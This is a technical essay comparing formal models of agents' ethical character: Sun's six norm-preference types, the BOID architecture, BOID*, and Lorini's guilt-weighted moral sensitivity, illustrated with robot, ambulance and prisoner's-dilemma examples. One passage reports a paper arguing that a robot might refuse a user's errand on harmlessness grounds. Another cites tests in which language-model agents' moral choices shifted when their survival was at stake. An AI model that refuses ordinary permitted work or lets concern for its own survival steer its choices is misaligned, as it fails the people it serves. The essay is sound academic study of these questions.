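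In the thesis, all six types use the prioritised version of out1, so any difference between two types comes from the preference rule. Sun chooses this logic to keep the explanation simple and says that other logics with explicit norms would work equally well.

### The case for strict priority

The main strength of Sun's scheme is that it keeps norms, goals and character separate. A designer can add a traffic rule without changing a robot's goals, or give it a new errand without changing its rules, and neither change affects its character. The designer can also hold the norms and goals fixed and ask what a different kind of agent would do. The scheme defines "selfish" and "social" exactly enough that two programmers who implement them should get the same behaviour.

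The social type also needs no exchange rate between duty and desire. A designer who adds moral value and utility together must decide how many minutes saved are worth one broken rule, and at any finite rate a large enough gain will outweigh a violation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar case for strict priority. It defines one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if we must uphold the first no matter how many violations of the second that requires. It argues that system-level instructions that encode moral principles, such as being harmless, should have this priority over a user's instructions. A robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee might therefore refuse, because the trip would violate the higher requirement not to kill.

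The same paper acknowledges that strict priority is much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and it relies on surrounding infrastructure to bring the system to a safe state. Sun's model avoids this difficulty by leaving out probability. Every profile has one definite outcome, so the status of a strategy never depends on chance. This keeps the definitions clean, but the model cannot represent the small risk of killing someone that a real car journey carries.

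### A robot and a corridor

Sun's thesis has no example that compares how the six types behave, so here is a small one. A hospital robot controls two variables, whether it takes the corridor (*p*), which is worth 1 to it, and whether it goes fast (*q*), which is worth 2. One norm, (⊤, ¬(*p* ∧ *q*)), forbids doing both. One explicit permission, (⊤, *p* ∧ ¬*q*), allows taking the corridor at low speed.

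| Strategy | Utility | Normative status |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, fast | 3 | prohibited |
| Other route, fast | 2 | negatively permitted |
| Corridor, slow | 1 | positively permitted |
| Other route, slow | 0 | negatively permitted |

Nothing is mandatory, because the norm excludes one combination and leaves the other three open. When the robot adds the permission to its obligations, the output contains *p* ∧ ¬*q*, so taking the corridor slowly is the only strategy that passes.

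The four utilities are all different, so they can stand for the strategies in a ranking. From best to worst, the types rank them like this:

| Type | With the permission | Without the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Selfish | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Negatively impartial | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 3 |
| Positively impartial | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Social | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 3 |
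| Moral | 1, then 2 and 0 tied, then 3 | 2, 1 and 0 tied, then 3 |

With the permission in place, the amoral and selfish robots speed down the corridor and break the norm. The selfish robot uses the norm only to break ties, and there are none here. The negatively impartial robot takes the other route fast and gets 2. The positively impartial, social and moral robots take the corridor slowly and get 1.

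These last three robots settle for 1, which is odd because going fast by the other route breaks no rule and is worth twice as much. They give it up only because somebody has explicitly permitted the slow corridor, which raises its status. In *Boolean Games with Norms*, Sun describes permissions in this logic as similar to weak obligations, and they work that way for these three types. A hospital that puts up a sign allowing robots to use the corridor at low speed probably doesn't mean that they should all go there. The negatively impartial type seems a better model than the social one for an agent that only wants to stay within the rules and otherwise pursue its goals.

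### The scale of moral sensitivity

Sun numbers the types from 0 for amoral to 5 for moral, in the order of the table. Emiliano Lorini's "degree of moral sensitivity" measures how strongly moral value affects an agent's preferences, and Sun claims that this degree rises with each type number. The positively impartial agent, type 3, should therefore be more sensitive than the negatively impartial agent, type 2.

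The corridor example becomes a counterexample once the hospital deletes the permission. No strategy is then positively permitted, so the positively impartial robot puts all four in its lower category and ranks them by utility alone. It speeds down the corridor and breaks the norm. The negatively impartial robot still complies, because it ranks every strategy the norm doesn't forbid above those it does. Even with the permission in place, the positively impartial robot's second choice was the prohibited strategy.

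The deletion didn't change what the robot had to do, because it only removed an explicit permission for something that was never forbidden. This situation is probably the usual one, since an agent that controls many morally indifferent variables will rarely have a strategy in either of the top two grades. When it has none, the positively impartial agent ranks outcomes exactly as the amoral one does, and the social agent ranks them exactly as the negatively impartial one does, which leaves four distinct types instead of six.

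One could repair the positively impartial type by making it also rank negatively permitted strategies above prohibited ones. But if all permissions rank below all obligations, as in the 2015 paper, the repaired agent is equivalent to the social agent. It would still put mandatory and positively permitted strategies in the same category, but this makes no difference because, under that assumption, a mandatory strategy makes all the others prohibited, so the agent never has to choose between a mandatory strategy and a positively permitted one.

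Placing the moral agent at the top of the scale is also doubtful. Any profile that a social agent ranks highest is also ranked highest by a moral agent, so the moral agent never complies better and only disregards utility when options comply equally well. Without the permission, the moral robot is indifferent between going fast and going slowly by the other route, although nobody benefits from the delay. A programmer would have to add a way to break the tie, and the obvious candidate is utility, which would make the robot a social agent again.

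Part of Sun's claim holds if "more sensitive" means less likely to do something prohibited, and permissions again rank below obligations. A selfish agent is then at least as sensitive as an amoral one, since it picks an option with the highest status among its most useful ones. Negatively impartial, social and moral agents never choose a prohibited strategy, because a consistent set of duties always leaves at least one that isn't prohibited. The positively impartial agent has no fixed place in this order, because it complies whenever it has a positively permitted strategy and otherwise does whatever is most useful to it.

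### Permissions that work as exceptions

In Sun's thesis, a permission can outrank an obligation. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may drive through a red light. Stopping is still mandatory for the ambulance, but driving on is "positively permitted". Suppose the ambulance controls only whether it stops, and its goal is to get the patient to hospital sooner, which it achieves by driving on.

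The amoral and selfish ambulances drive on because it is useful. The positively impartial ambulance also drives on, because adding the higher-ranked permission makes driving on pass its test and stopping fail. The social and moral ambulances wait at the light because they grade mandatory actions above positively permitted ones. The negatively impartial ambulance also waits, because the obligation alone forbids driving on. So the two types supposed to be most sensitive to norms are among those that disregard the exception.

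The result also depends on details that ought not to matter. Suppose the ambulance also controls its siren, and the norms permit it to drive on with the siren sounding. The duty to stop doesn't settle whether the siren should be on, so no complete strategy is mandatory any more. Driving on with the siren is positively permitted, which is now the highest status, so the social ambulance drives through the light.

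A programmer can avoid all this by writing the exception into the obligation: if the light is red and there is no emergency, the ambulance ought to stop. The obligation then doesn't apply during an emergency call, and a social ambulance drives on in both versions. But this makes explicit norms less convenient, because adding an exception now means rewriting the obligation.

### Normative Nash equilibrium

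When several agents act at once, the standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own strategy. Sun and Robaldo define a normative Nash equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game after the norms have reordered each agent's preferences. The agents may have different ethical types.

Two of Sun's earlier papers use a simpler idea, the legal Nash equilibrium, in which every agent uses a legal strategy and none can gain by switching to another legal one. If "legal" means negatively permitted, legal Nash equilibria are exactly the normative equilibria among negatively impartial agents. Adding ethical types makes it possible to study groups in which only some agents obey the law.

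A game may have no equilibrium in which every agent sticks to a single strategy. For example, suppose one agent sets *p* and wants *p* and *q* to match, while another sets *q* and wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them loses and would rather switch. Bonzon and colleagues show that a two-player game with opposite goals has such an equilibrium only if one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. They do not consider norms, but a norm can create an equilibrium here. If *p* is obligatory and the agent that controls it is social, that agent makes *p* true. The other agent then makes *q* false, and neither wants to change, even though the social agent always loses.

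The difference between amoral and selfish agents can also matter. In an abstract example from Sun and Robaldo, one agent controls *p*, ought to make it true and has the goal *p* ∧ *q*. The other controls *q*, has explicit permission to make it true and has the goal *p* ∨ *q*. Let *p* be, for instance, "the first agent works" and *q* be "the second agent swims". The first agent then gets 1 if it works and the second swims, and the second gets 1 if either happens. If the first agent works, the second already gets 1, so it gains nothing by swimming.

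If both agents are amoral, there are therefore two equilibria: work and swim, with utilities (1, 1), and work without swimming, with (0, 1). If they are selfish, only the first remains, because the permission gives swimming a higher status, which breaks the swimmer's tie in its favor. The swimmer then helps the other agent without having a goal to do so. This will happen often when utilities are only 1 or 0, as in Sun's thesis, but rarely when goals have finely graded weights, because few outcomes will then tie.

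### The cooperation game

Now take two agents that can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects itself. The proposition *c* means that the first agent cooperates, and *d* means that the second does. The first agent has the goals ⟨*d*, 2⟩ and ⟨¬*c*, 1⟩, and the second has ⟨*c*, 2⟩ and ⟨¬*d*, 1⟩. The norms (⊤, *c*) and (⊤, *d*) require both to cooperate.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
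|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| First defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, defecting adds 1 to an agent's own utility and takes 2 from the other's. An amoral agent ignores the norms and defects, so two amoral agents get (1, 1). A social agent compares status before utility. Cooperating is mandatory and defecting is prohibited, so it cooperates whatever the other does, and two social agents get (2, 2). Two social agents therefore each do better than two amoral agents, even when judged by utility alone, as an amoral agent would judge it.

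If a social agent meets an amoral one, the only normative equilibrium gives the social agent a utility of 0 and the amoral agent 3. The social agent keeps cooperating even though defecting would raise its utility to 1, because its preference rule doesn't let it make cooperation conditional on how the other agent behaves. A designer could put that condition into the norms, for example by requiring cooperation only with agents known to cooperate, if the environment contains the facts needed to identify them.

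In this game, selfish agents defect because they never rank cooperating and defecting equally. Negatively impartial, positively impartial and moral agents cooperate, as social agents do. These four types always choose the same strategy when norms make one mandatory and permissions rank below obligations. They can differ only when the norms leave more than one strategy open.

In one game from Sun's *Boolean Games with Norms*, the two prisoners are brothers who are morally required to protect each other. Each gets 2 for betraying the other and another 3 if the other stays silent. The formal version obliges only one brother to stay silent and permits the other to do so. By the paper's definition, this game has an equilibrium in negatively legal strategies, although Sun concludes that it has none. In this equilibrium, the obliged brother stays silent and gets 0, while the other betrays him and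 gets 5. The obliged brother has no other legal strategy, and the betrayer would drop to 3 by staying silent.

If the brothers may use only positively permitted strategies, both stay silent and get 3 each. So two positively impartial brothers do better together than two negatively impartial ones, as we would expect from Sun's scale. The permission again works like a weak obligation, but this time it helps the brothers.

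Norms can also help when nobody is tempted to cheat. In another game from the same paper, both agents get 2 if *p* and *q* are true, 3 if both are false, and nothing otherwise. Amoral agents could settle on either matching pair, and neither would abandon the worse pair on its own, since both would then get 0. Norms requiring ¬*p* and ¬*q* lead two social agents to the better pair. One social agent is enough, because an amoral partner will match its choice to get 3. But norms requiring *p* and *q* would keep social agents at the worse pair, because the preference rules work the same way whether the norms are good or bad.

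An agent with a fixed type plays the same way however someone describes the game, as long as its norms, goals and facts stay the same. Language models don't appear to have a fixed type. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports tests of language-model agents in prisoner's dilemmas and in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. The tests varied the game, whether the agent's survival was at risk, and whether the story involved privacy protection, green production, contractual reporting or no moral theme. The agents' morality scores changed systematically with all three.

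One explanation in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* is that the agents are competitors in the privacy and production stories but business partners in the reporting story. Sun's model could represent this by adding "we are partners" to the facts and making cooperation obligatory only between partners. A social agent would then cooperate with partners and defect against competitors, and the model would explicitly state the norm behind the difference.

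## Character as the order in which beliefs, duties, intentions and desires override one another

Sun's six types cover only conflicts between an agent's duties and its utility. An agent that acts over time also has beliefs, which may rule out what it wants, and plans it made earlier. In 2001 Broersen and colleagues proposed BOID, an agent architecture named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It adds obligations to the belief-desire-intention model, a standard design for software agents in which an intention is something the agent has already decided to do. A BOID agent's type is the order in which the four components override one another.

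### How a BOID agent reaches its conclusions

Each component contains defeasible rules of the form *a* ⇒ *x*, meaning "if *a*, then *x*, unless an earlier conclusion contradicts *x*". A rule's meaning depends on its component. In the belief component, *rain* ⇒ *wet* means the agent believes it will get wet if it rains. In the obligation component, *promise* ⇒ *meet* means the agent ought to meet a friend if it has promised to.

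An ordering function gives each rule a number, and lower numbers go first. All the rules in one component must come before all the rules in another, so the numbers rank the components as well as the rules inside them. The agent then calculates:

1. Start with the observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find the rules whose condition is already in the set and whose conclusion the set neither contains nor contradicts.
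3. Apply the rule with the lowest number, and add its conclusion and everything that follows logically.
4. Repeat until no rule applies.

The finished set is called an extension. (The 2001 definition omits the words "neither contains", so taken literally it would apply the same rule for ever. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, add the missing condition.)

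One of Broersen and colleagues' examples is a smoker whose office is a non-smoking area. The agent believes that smoking is banned there, has a duty not to smoke where it is banned, and wants to smoke. Let us add a belief that smoking will set off the alarm. A social agent applies duties before desires, and a selfish agent does the opposite:

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | I am in my office | I am in my office |
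| Belief | this is a non-smoking area | this is a non-smoking area |
| Next rule | duty: don't smoke | desire: smoke |
| Next rule | none, since the desire contradicts the duty | belief: the alarm will go off |
| Outcome | doesn't smoke | smokes and expects the alarm |

The selfish agent returns to its beliefs after applying the desire, and only then foresees the alarm. This feedback also reveals conflicts that aren't apparent from the rules alone. In Dastani and van der Torre's example, an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington ought to take a cheap room and wants to stay near the venue. The duty and the desire conflict only because the agent believes that no cheap room is near the venue. The social agent books a cheap room farther away, while the selfish agent pays more to stay close.

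### Fifteen conflicts and six realistic orders

A conflict can involve any combination of the four components, so there are fifteen kinds. Four arise within a single component, as when someone wants to smoke and also wants to be healthy. Six involve two components, as when someone wants a nap but intends to catch a plane, or plans to visit their mother-in-law but their car has broken down. Four involve three components, and one involves all four. Ordering the components does not settle conflicts within a component, so the agent also needs a ranking of its individual duties and its individual desires.

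Four components can stand in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep only the six in which beliefs come first, and call these realistic. An agent that put desires first might plan a long holiday while believing that it can't get time off work, which is wishful thinking. This table shows which attitude wins under each realistic order, with the letters running from the strongest component to the weakest:

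| Order | Duty against desire | Intention against duty | Intention against desire | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | duty | intention | intention | social, stable |
| BOID | duty | duty | intention | social |
| BODI | duty | duty | desire | social, open-minded |
| BIDO | desire | intention | intention | selfish, stable |
| BDIO | desire | intention | desire | selfish |
| BDOI | desire | duty | desire | selfish, open-minded |

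A stable agent sticks to its earlier intentions against both new duties and new desires. An open-minded agent gives them up for either. (Dastani and van der Torre use "stable" more loosely, for any agent whose intentions override its desires, so they also count BOID as stable.)

A type need not rank every pair of attitudes. Dastani and van der Torre describe somebody who must settle a debt, wants a holiday, intends to attend a conference and can afford only one of them. He pays the debt on one occasion and chooses the conference on another, but takes the holiday only when the conference falls through and his mother pays the debt. His duties and intentions don't override each other, but both override his desires. Including such partial orders, there are nineteen realistic types, ranging from one that requires only that beliefs come first to six that rank all four attitudes.

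An agent also need not give all its duties the same rank. Dastani and van der Torre allow a designer to split a component such as duties, so that an agent could rank serious duties above its desires and its desires above office etiquette. This is more plausible than a uniform order, but "social" and "selfish" then no longer describe the agent as a whole.

Giving beliefs priority causes problems when the rules don't specify times. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it green. This is realistic, since the agent can paint the fence. But if the rules use only "white" and "green", the belief overrides the desire. The designer has to write "white now" and "green later", or the agent can never set out to change anything it has noticed.

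### Social agents that break their duties

Broersen and colleagues point out that even a social agent in BOID can violate a duty if it earlier intended to do otherwise and isn't open-minded enough to reconsider. For example, a person of type BIOD who intends to go to the cinema and then learns of a duty to visit their mother still goes to the cinema. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) therefore overstates the case when it describes BOID's socially responsible agents as always choosing actions that fulfil their obligations.

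Giving intentions this power keeps an agent's plans stable, since an agent that reopened every decision would finish little. But the conclusions an agent settles on in one round become its prior intentions in the next, whatever their source, so a desire adopted earlier can override a duty that arises later. Suppose a BIOD agent wants to smoke in its office on Tuesday and decides on Monday to do so, when no duty forbids it. On Tuesday morning the office becomes a non-smoking area. Monday's desire is now an intention, so it overrides the new duty, and the agent smokes unless something prompts it to reconsider.

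Even without intentions, a social agent's compliance depends on how its duties are worded. Another of the fifteen conflicts uses the rule "if I smoke, I should smoke in a smoking area". The agent wants to smoke and believes that it is not in a smoking area. At first the duty doesn't apply, because the agent hasn't concluded that it will smoke, so its desire leads it to conclude that it will. The duty's condition now holds, but its conclusion contradicts the agent's belief about where it is, so the duty fails and the agent smokes in a non-smoking area. It would have complied if the duty had been worded "don't smoke in a non-smoking area".

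### Al, Bob and Chris

This failure comes from applying one rule at a time without looking ahead. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, had already described a case where looking ahead matters. Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob, and a norm requires him to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do it. Al has no duty to tell Bob until he decides against the task, but that potential duty should affect his decision. The task may be trivial, but leaving Bob uninformed would make Al look unreliable.

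In Broersen and colleagues' version, Al also has an obligation to Chris, and he can't meet both this and his obligation to Bob. Many methods for resolving conflicts find the smallest set of statements that can't all hold and drop one of them. Here that set contains only the two obligations, so Al would choose between them without considering the norm about telling Bob.

BOID avoids this by working out complete extensions before choosing between them. Suppose that Al can't reach Bob today. If he helps Bob, his extension says that he helps Bob and lets Chris down. If he helps Chris, it says that he lets Bob down without warning and looks unreliable. Al can now compare the two outcomes in full. (This simplifies the original norm, which concerns what Al *intends*. Dignum and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a way to represent its own intentions inside its norms.)

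Another component picks one extension and passes it to a planner. If no feasible plan exists, it sends the next best extension. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose, such as picking at random or taking the extension with the most desires, but concede that they all have drawbacks. This leaves open how much it matters that Al looks unreliable.

Comparing extensions can't help if none of them is the right answer, as in Hansen's party puzzle. The highest-ranked rule, from the agent's mother, is not to drive if it drinks. That rule applies only once the agent has decided to drink, so a BOID agent first applies a friend's rule and concludes that it will drive, then applies an acquaintance's rule and concludes that it will drink. The mother's rule now applies, but its conclusion contradicts the decision to drive. The agent therefore drinks and drives, which breaks the most important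 of the three norms.

Treating the norms as equals and computing every extension doesn't help. The agent drinks in every extension because no rule has "don't drink" as its conclusion. Sun and Robaldo's prioritised logic does better because it compares whole sets of norms. Rewording your mother's instruction as an unconditional ban gives the full answer in BOID too.

### Where goals come from

Older designs, such as the Procedural Reasoning System, gave an agent its goals in advance and let it select among them. Dastani and van der Torre present BOID as a way to generate goals from the agent's other attitudes, with a separate module that plans how to achieve them. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, go further in separating goals from their sources. An agent's desires may conflict or be impossible to satisfy, but it should be able to achieve its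 goals together. They also distinguish obligations, which an agent owes to particular parties and which usually carry penalties, from norms, their term for a society's general conventions.

In one example, a software agent is buying a book for someone who can spend at most $50. It orders from Amazon for $40, then learns that it has won an eBay auction at $35 and that a broker, El Cheapo, has found a copy for $28. It is now committed to all three. Cancelling at Amazon costs $10, so paying Amazon is the best choice for avoiding penalties. Paying eBay is the best choice by convention, because breaking a public commitment does the most social harm. Paying El Cheapo is the best choice for saving money, because it costs $38 even with the Amazon fee.

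Dignum and colleagues connect this problem to Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory. It shows that no general method of combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single ranking always decides. One option is to drop that last condition and let one source prevail. An agent that ranks obligations first, then conventions, then desires is "dutiful", while one that puts conventions first is "social" and one that puts desires first is "hedonistic". BOID's types and Sun's lexicographic types violate the same condition.

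Dignum and colleagues want something more flexible. They consider putting all three sources on a common scale, but object that fixed weights ignore the situation: an extra $10 matters less to somebody with a high income. This objection is weak, since a utility function can easily make money worth less to the rich. They suggest a majority rule instead, under which the agent picks an option that ranks first on at least two of the sources. This rule fails in the bookshop case, where each source ranks a different option first. The agent in the story changes the situation and reaches a solution that no ranking of the original three options would have produced. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee, finds that the eBay seller misdescribed the book and cancels the bid, and then orders through El Cheapo.

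### Giving reasons for the order

A fixed order determines which rule wins but does not include the reason. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID gets the right answer if the designer gives the duty to help a higher priority, but the agent does not represent the reasoning behind that priority.

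The revised architecture, BOID*, adds rules that lead from a purpose back to a means, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break a promise, meet the friend". The agent starts from what it hopes to bring about, traces chains of means and conditions back from there, and discards any chain that its firm beliefs rule out. The designer ranks saving life above keeping promises, so the agent chooses the chain that leads to helping the child. It then revises its intentions by adding "if a child is drowning, help" and demoting its earlier intention to go to lunch, so that the lunch plan no longer blocks the urgent duty to help.

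(The demotion needs care in a program. BOID* sets the old intention's number to 0, but its procedure for generating goals still applies the lowest number first, which would move that intention to the front.)

This explanation is better than just assigning a number to each act, and one ranking of values can cover many situations. But the designer still supplies that ranking, and BOID* does not explain why the values are ranked that way.

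BOID* also prevents a form of wishful thinking that can occur even when beliefs come first. Suppose an agent wants decaf and believes it can have decaf only if the café has some. In BOID, this belief is the rule *have decaf* ⇒ *decaf available*. The desire adds "have decaf" to the set, the feedback loop returns this to the beliefs, and the agent concludes that decaf is available because it wants some. In BOID*, availability is a condition to check, and the agent forms only a conditional intention to have decaf if there is any.

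Interest in such agents continues with language models. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) envisions software engineering agents that have beliefs, desires, intentions and memory, and that coordinate with people and one another under commitments, obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The paper proposes how to build these agents but does not test whether their attitudes would stay in a fixed order.

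### What BOID adds to Sun's types, and what it lacks

Sun's agents have no intentions, so they can't be stable or open-minded, and they have no planner to check whether a choice is feasible. BOID also handles some broken duties better. An example is a variant of the earlier case of John and his neighbours, in which he wants to stay at home and doesn't care whether he tells them he is coming.

Sun's selfish John stays at home but is indifferent about whether he tells his neighbours to expect him, because both ways of staying are prohibited. A selfish BOID agent first concludes that it will stay. That conclusion overrides the duty to go but triggers the contrary-to-duty obligation not to tell the neighbours it is coming, so the agent doesn't tell them. In Sun's method, this obligation has no effect on John's choice.

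However, the duty to go disappears from the result, because in BOID a defeated duty never becomes a conclusion. Sun's selfish agent, by contrast, can derive a duty and knowingly act against it. To report what it has violated, a BOID agent would have to check its rules again after deciding.

In the 2005 paper, Broersen and colleagues bring the two approaches closer by giving each component its own input/output logic and specifying the order of the components separately. Beliefs should include their inputs among their outputs, since an agent should believe what it observes, but desires should not, because someone who wants to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt doesn't necessarily want the pain. As in Sun and Robaldo's model, the designer picks both a logic and an order, assuming that these are separate choices.

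BOID has no counterpart to Sun's grades of permission. Broersen and colleagues group permissions with obligations, but a rule can only add its conclusion, so it can't express permission to swim, which doesn't imply that the agent will or should swim. One benefit is that a social BOID agent avoids the odd behaviour of Sun's hospital robot, which took the slow corridor merely because a sign allowed it.

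The lack of utilities matters more. Rules have an order but no weights, so one desire that comes first overrides ten later ones that conflict with it, even if the ten together would bring the agent far more satisfaction. Broersen and colleagues mention attaching gains and losses to the rules but leave this for further research.

The BOID model covers only a single agent, for which others matter only through its norms and commitments. In the cooperation game, a BOID agent could believe that its partner will defect, but it cannot work this out from the partner's goals and type. Sun's normative equilibrium derives the partner's choice from that information.

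## Weighing morality against utility, and revising a ranking of outcomes

In Sun's model and in BOID, an agent that puts duty first does so even when the duty is minor and the gain from breaking it is large. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, instead gives morality a weight. Each outcome has a utility for each agent and an ideality, a number measuring how morally good the outcome is. Each agent has a degree of moral sensitivity, which determines how much ideality counts relative to the agent's utility.

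Lorini contrasts two views of how morality affects preferences. The economist John Harsanyi treats desires and moral values as separate inputs. Amartya Sen treats a moral value as a ranking of whole preference orderings, so a selfish agent could consistently think it better to be a social one. Lorini follows Harsanyi. In one version of the model, an agent's moral sensitivity runs from 0, where its preferences follow its desires alone, to a maximum, where they follow its moral values alone. Increasing sensitivity shifts weight from desires to moral values.

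### Guilt as a deduction from utility

In games, sensitivity works through guilt. Let *u*(*s*) be an agent's utility in outcome *s*, *I*(*s*) the ideality of *s*, and *κ* the agent's sensitivity, which is zero or more. Let *B*(*s*) be the highest ideality the agent could have reached by changing only its own strategy, given what the others actually did. Then:

- guilt(*s*) = *κ* × (*B*(*s*) − *I*(*s*))
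- adjusted utility(*s*) = *u*(*s*) − guilt(*s*)

The agent chooses by adjusted utility. (*Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) writes guilt as a negative number and adds it, which is equivalent.) When an agent compares its own options, the others' choices are fixed, so *B*(*s*) is the same for every option and the agent chooses exactly as if it were maximising *u* + *κI*. Guilt is a way of weighing morality against utility, and a robot can use the formula without feeling anything.

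The gap *B*(*s*) − *I*(*s*) measures the agent's responsibility. It is zero if the agent could not have improved the outcome alone, however bad that outcome was. This measure helps with the earlier case of the two robots and the fire, where at least one ought to call the fire brigade but neither has a duty of its own. Suppose calling lowers a robot's utility by 1, and ideality is 1 if somebody calls and 0 if nobody does. If both stay silent, each could have raised the ideality by 1, so each incurs guilt of *κ*. A robot with sensitivity *κ* above 1 will therefore call if it expects the other not to, whereas Sun's social robots both stay silent.

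Under the same definition, agents incur no guilt for failing a duty that needs several of them at once. If it takes two robots to lift a beam off somebody and neither tries, neither is guilty, because neither could have lifted it alone.

### The cooperation game with guilt

In the cooperation game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Lorini takes ideality from John Rawls's idea that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members, so the ideality of an outcome is the utility of whoever gets less. That makes it 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 otherwise. With sensitivities *κ*₁ and *κ*₂, the adjusted utilities are:

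| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | (2, 2) | (−*κ*₁, 3 − 2*κ*₂) |
| First defects | (3 − 2*κ*₁, −*κ*₂) | (1, 1) |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2*κ*₁ for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when *κ*₁ is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if both sensitivities are above 1/2. Mutual defection is also stable, because an agent that cooperates with a defector lowers its own utility from 1 to 0. It also incurs guilt for this loss, since it is now the worse-off agent.

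A sensitive agent thus has to guess what its partner will do. If it thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* − *κ*(1 − *p*) from cooperating and (3 − 2*κ*)*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above (1 + *κ*)/(3*κ*). An agent with sensitivity *κ* = 1 therefore cooperates only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will. At *κ* = 10 the threshold falls to about 37%, and no agent, however sensitive, cooperates if it thinks the probability is below a third.

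Sun's social agents cooperate whatever the other agent does. Two of them always reach (2, 2), while two of Lorini's sensitive agents can get stuck at (1, 1) because neither trusts the other. But against an amoral partner, a social agent gets 0, while a sensitive agent defects and gets 1.

This difference comes from the choice of ideality rather than from weighing. An agent that ranked outcomes strictly by the worse-off agent's utility, and used its own utility only to break ties, would also cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A weighing agent, in turn, can cooperate unconditionally if ideality is Harsanyi's measure, the sum of everybody's utilities, which Gaudou and colleagues also try. The sum is 4 if both agents cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both do, so defecting always lowers ideality by 1 and raises the defector's own utility by 1. An agent with sensitivity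 above 1 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, as a social agent would.

### Which measure pays

Gaudou and colleagues simulated both measures with 101 agents whose sensitivities ran from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The program paired them at random for 5,000 rounds. After a first move made without information, each agent expected a partner to cooperate as often as that partner had so far, and chose the strategy with the higher expected adjusted utility. The researchers then compared the agents' utilities without the deduction for guilt.

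When ideality was the sum of the agents' utilities, less sensitive agents did better on average because they exploited the more sensitive ones. When it was the worse-off agent's utility, more sensitive agents did better because they cooperated with one another and learned to defect against defectors. Gaudou and colleagues conclude that the Rawlsian values are the ones that would survive evolution.

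That conclusion is a bit strong for this simulation. All but six of the agents had a sensitivity above 1/2, so cooperative partners were easy to find, and no agents reproduced or died out. The researchers also report the same result in all 20 runs despite the random first moves. This is surprising, because if two sensitive agents both defect at first, the formula gives them no reason ever to stop. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) study guilt and fairness norms further. Lorini summarizes this joint work as showing that sensitivity to the fairness norm is associated with higher long-term gains, and that evolution selects relatively high sensitivities when agents also learn.

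People's behaviour looks more like the Rawlsian agent's than the social agent's. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) reports that in experimental games many people cooperate against their material interest, but they do so reciprocally. They also often punish unkindness, and past events influence them. The distribution of payoffs seems to matter too. When a trust experiment in *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) doubled the first player's initial allocation, prosocial behaviour fell by roughly half, as a dislike of unequal payoffs would predict. These findings don't settle how a robot ought to behave, but a robot that works among people will meet conditional cooperators, and it needn't treat them as it would treat exploiters.

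### Sun's types as degrees of sensitivity

Ideality can come from the normative status of the agent's own strategy instead of from utilities, with 0 for prohibited, 1 for negatively permitted, 2 for positively permitted and 3 for mandatory. Four of Sun's types are then degrees of sensitivity. If the hospital robot is explicitly permitted to take the corridor slowly, its options are to take the corridor fast (utility 3, prohibited), the other route fast (utility 2, negatively permitted), the corridor slowly (utility 1, positively permitted) or the other route slowly (utility 0, negatively permitted).

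| Sensitivity | Ranking by utility, best first | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | amoral |
| 0.1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | selfish |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 | none of the six |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0, 3 | social |

An agent is selfish in Sun's sense if its sensitivity is positive but only large enough to break ties in utility. A sensitivity below a third of the smallest difference in utility is always small enough, since grades differ by at most 3. An agent is social if its sensitivity is larger than the range of its utilities, because a difference of one grade then outweighs any gain in utility. The moral type, which ignores utility, lies at the maximum of Lorini's other scale.

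The two impartial types need a high sensitivity and a different ideality, which is 1 for passing their test and 0 for failing it. They differ from the social type in what they count as moral, not in how much morality matters to them, so Sun's numbering of all six types by rising sensitivity doesn't capture the difference.

### Trade-offs against strict priority

The table also narrows the disagreement between people who want duty and utility to trade off and people who want duty to come strictly first. If a designer knows the largest gain the agent could ever be offered, a high enough sensitivity produces the same behaviour as strict priority. The two views lead to different behaviour when gains have no known limit or when the agent can't be sure of complying.

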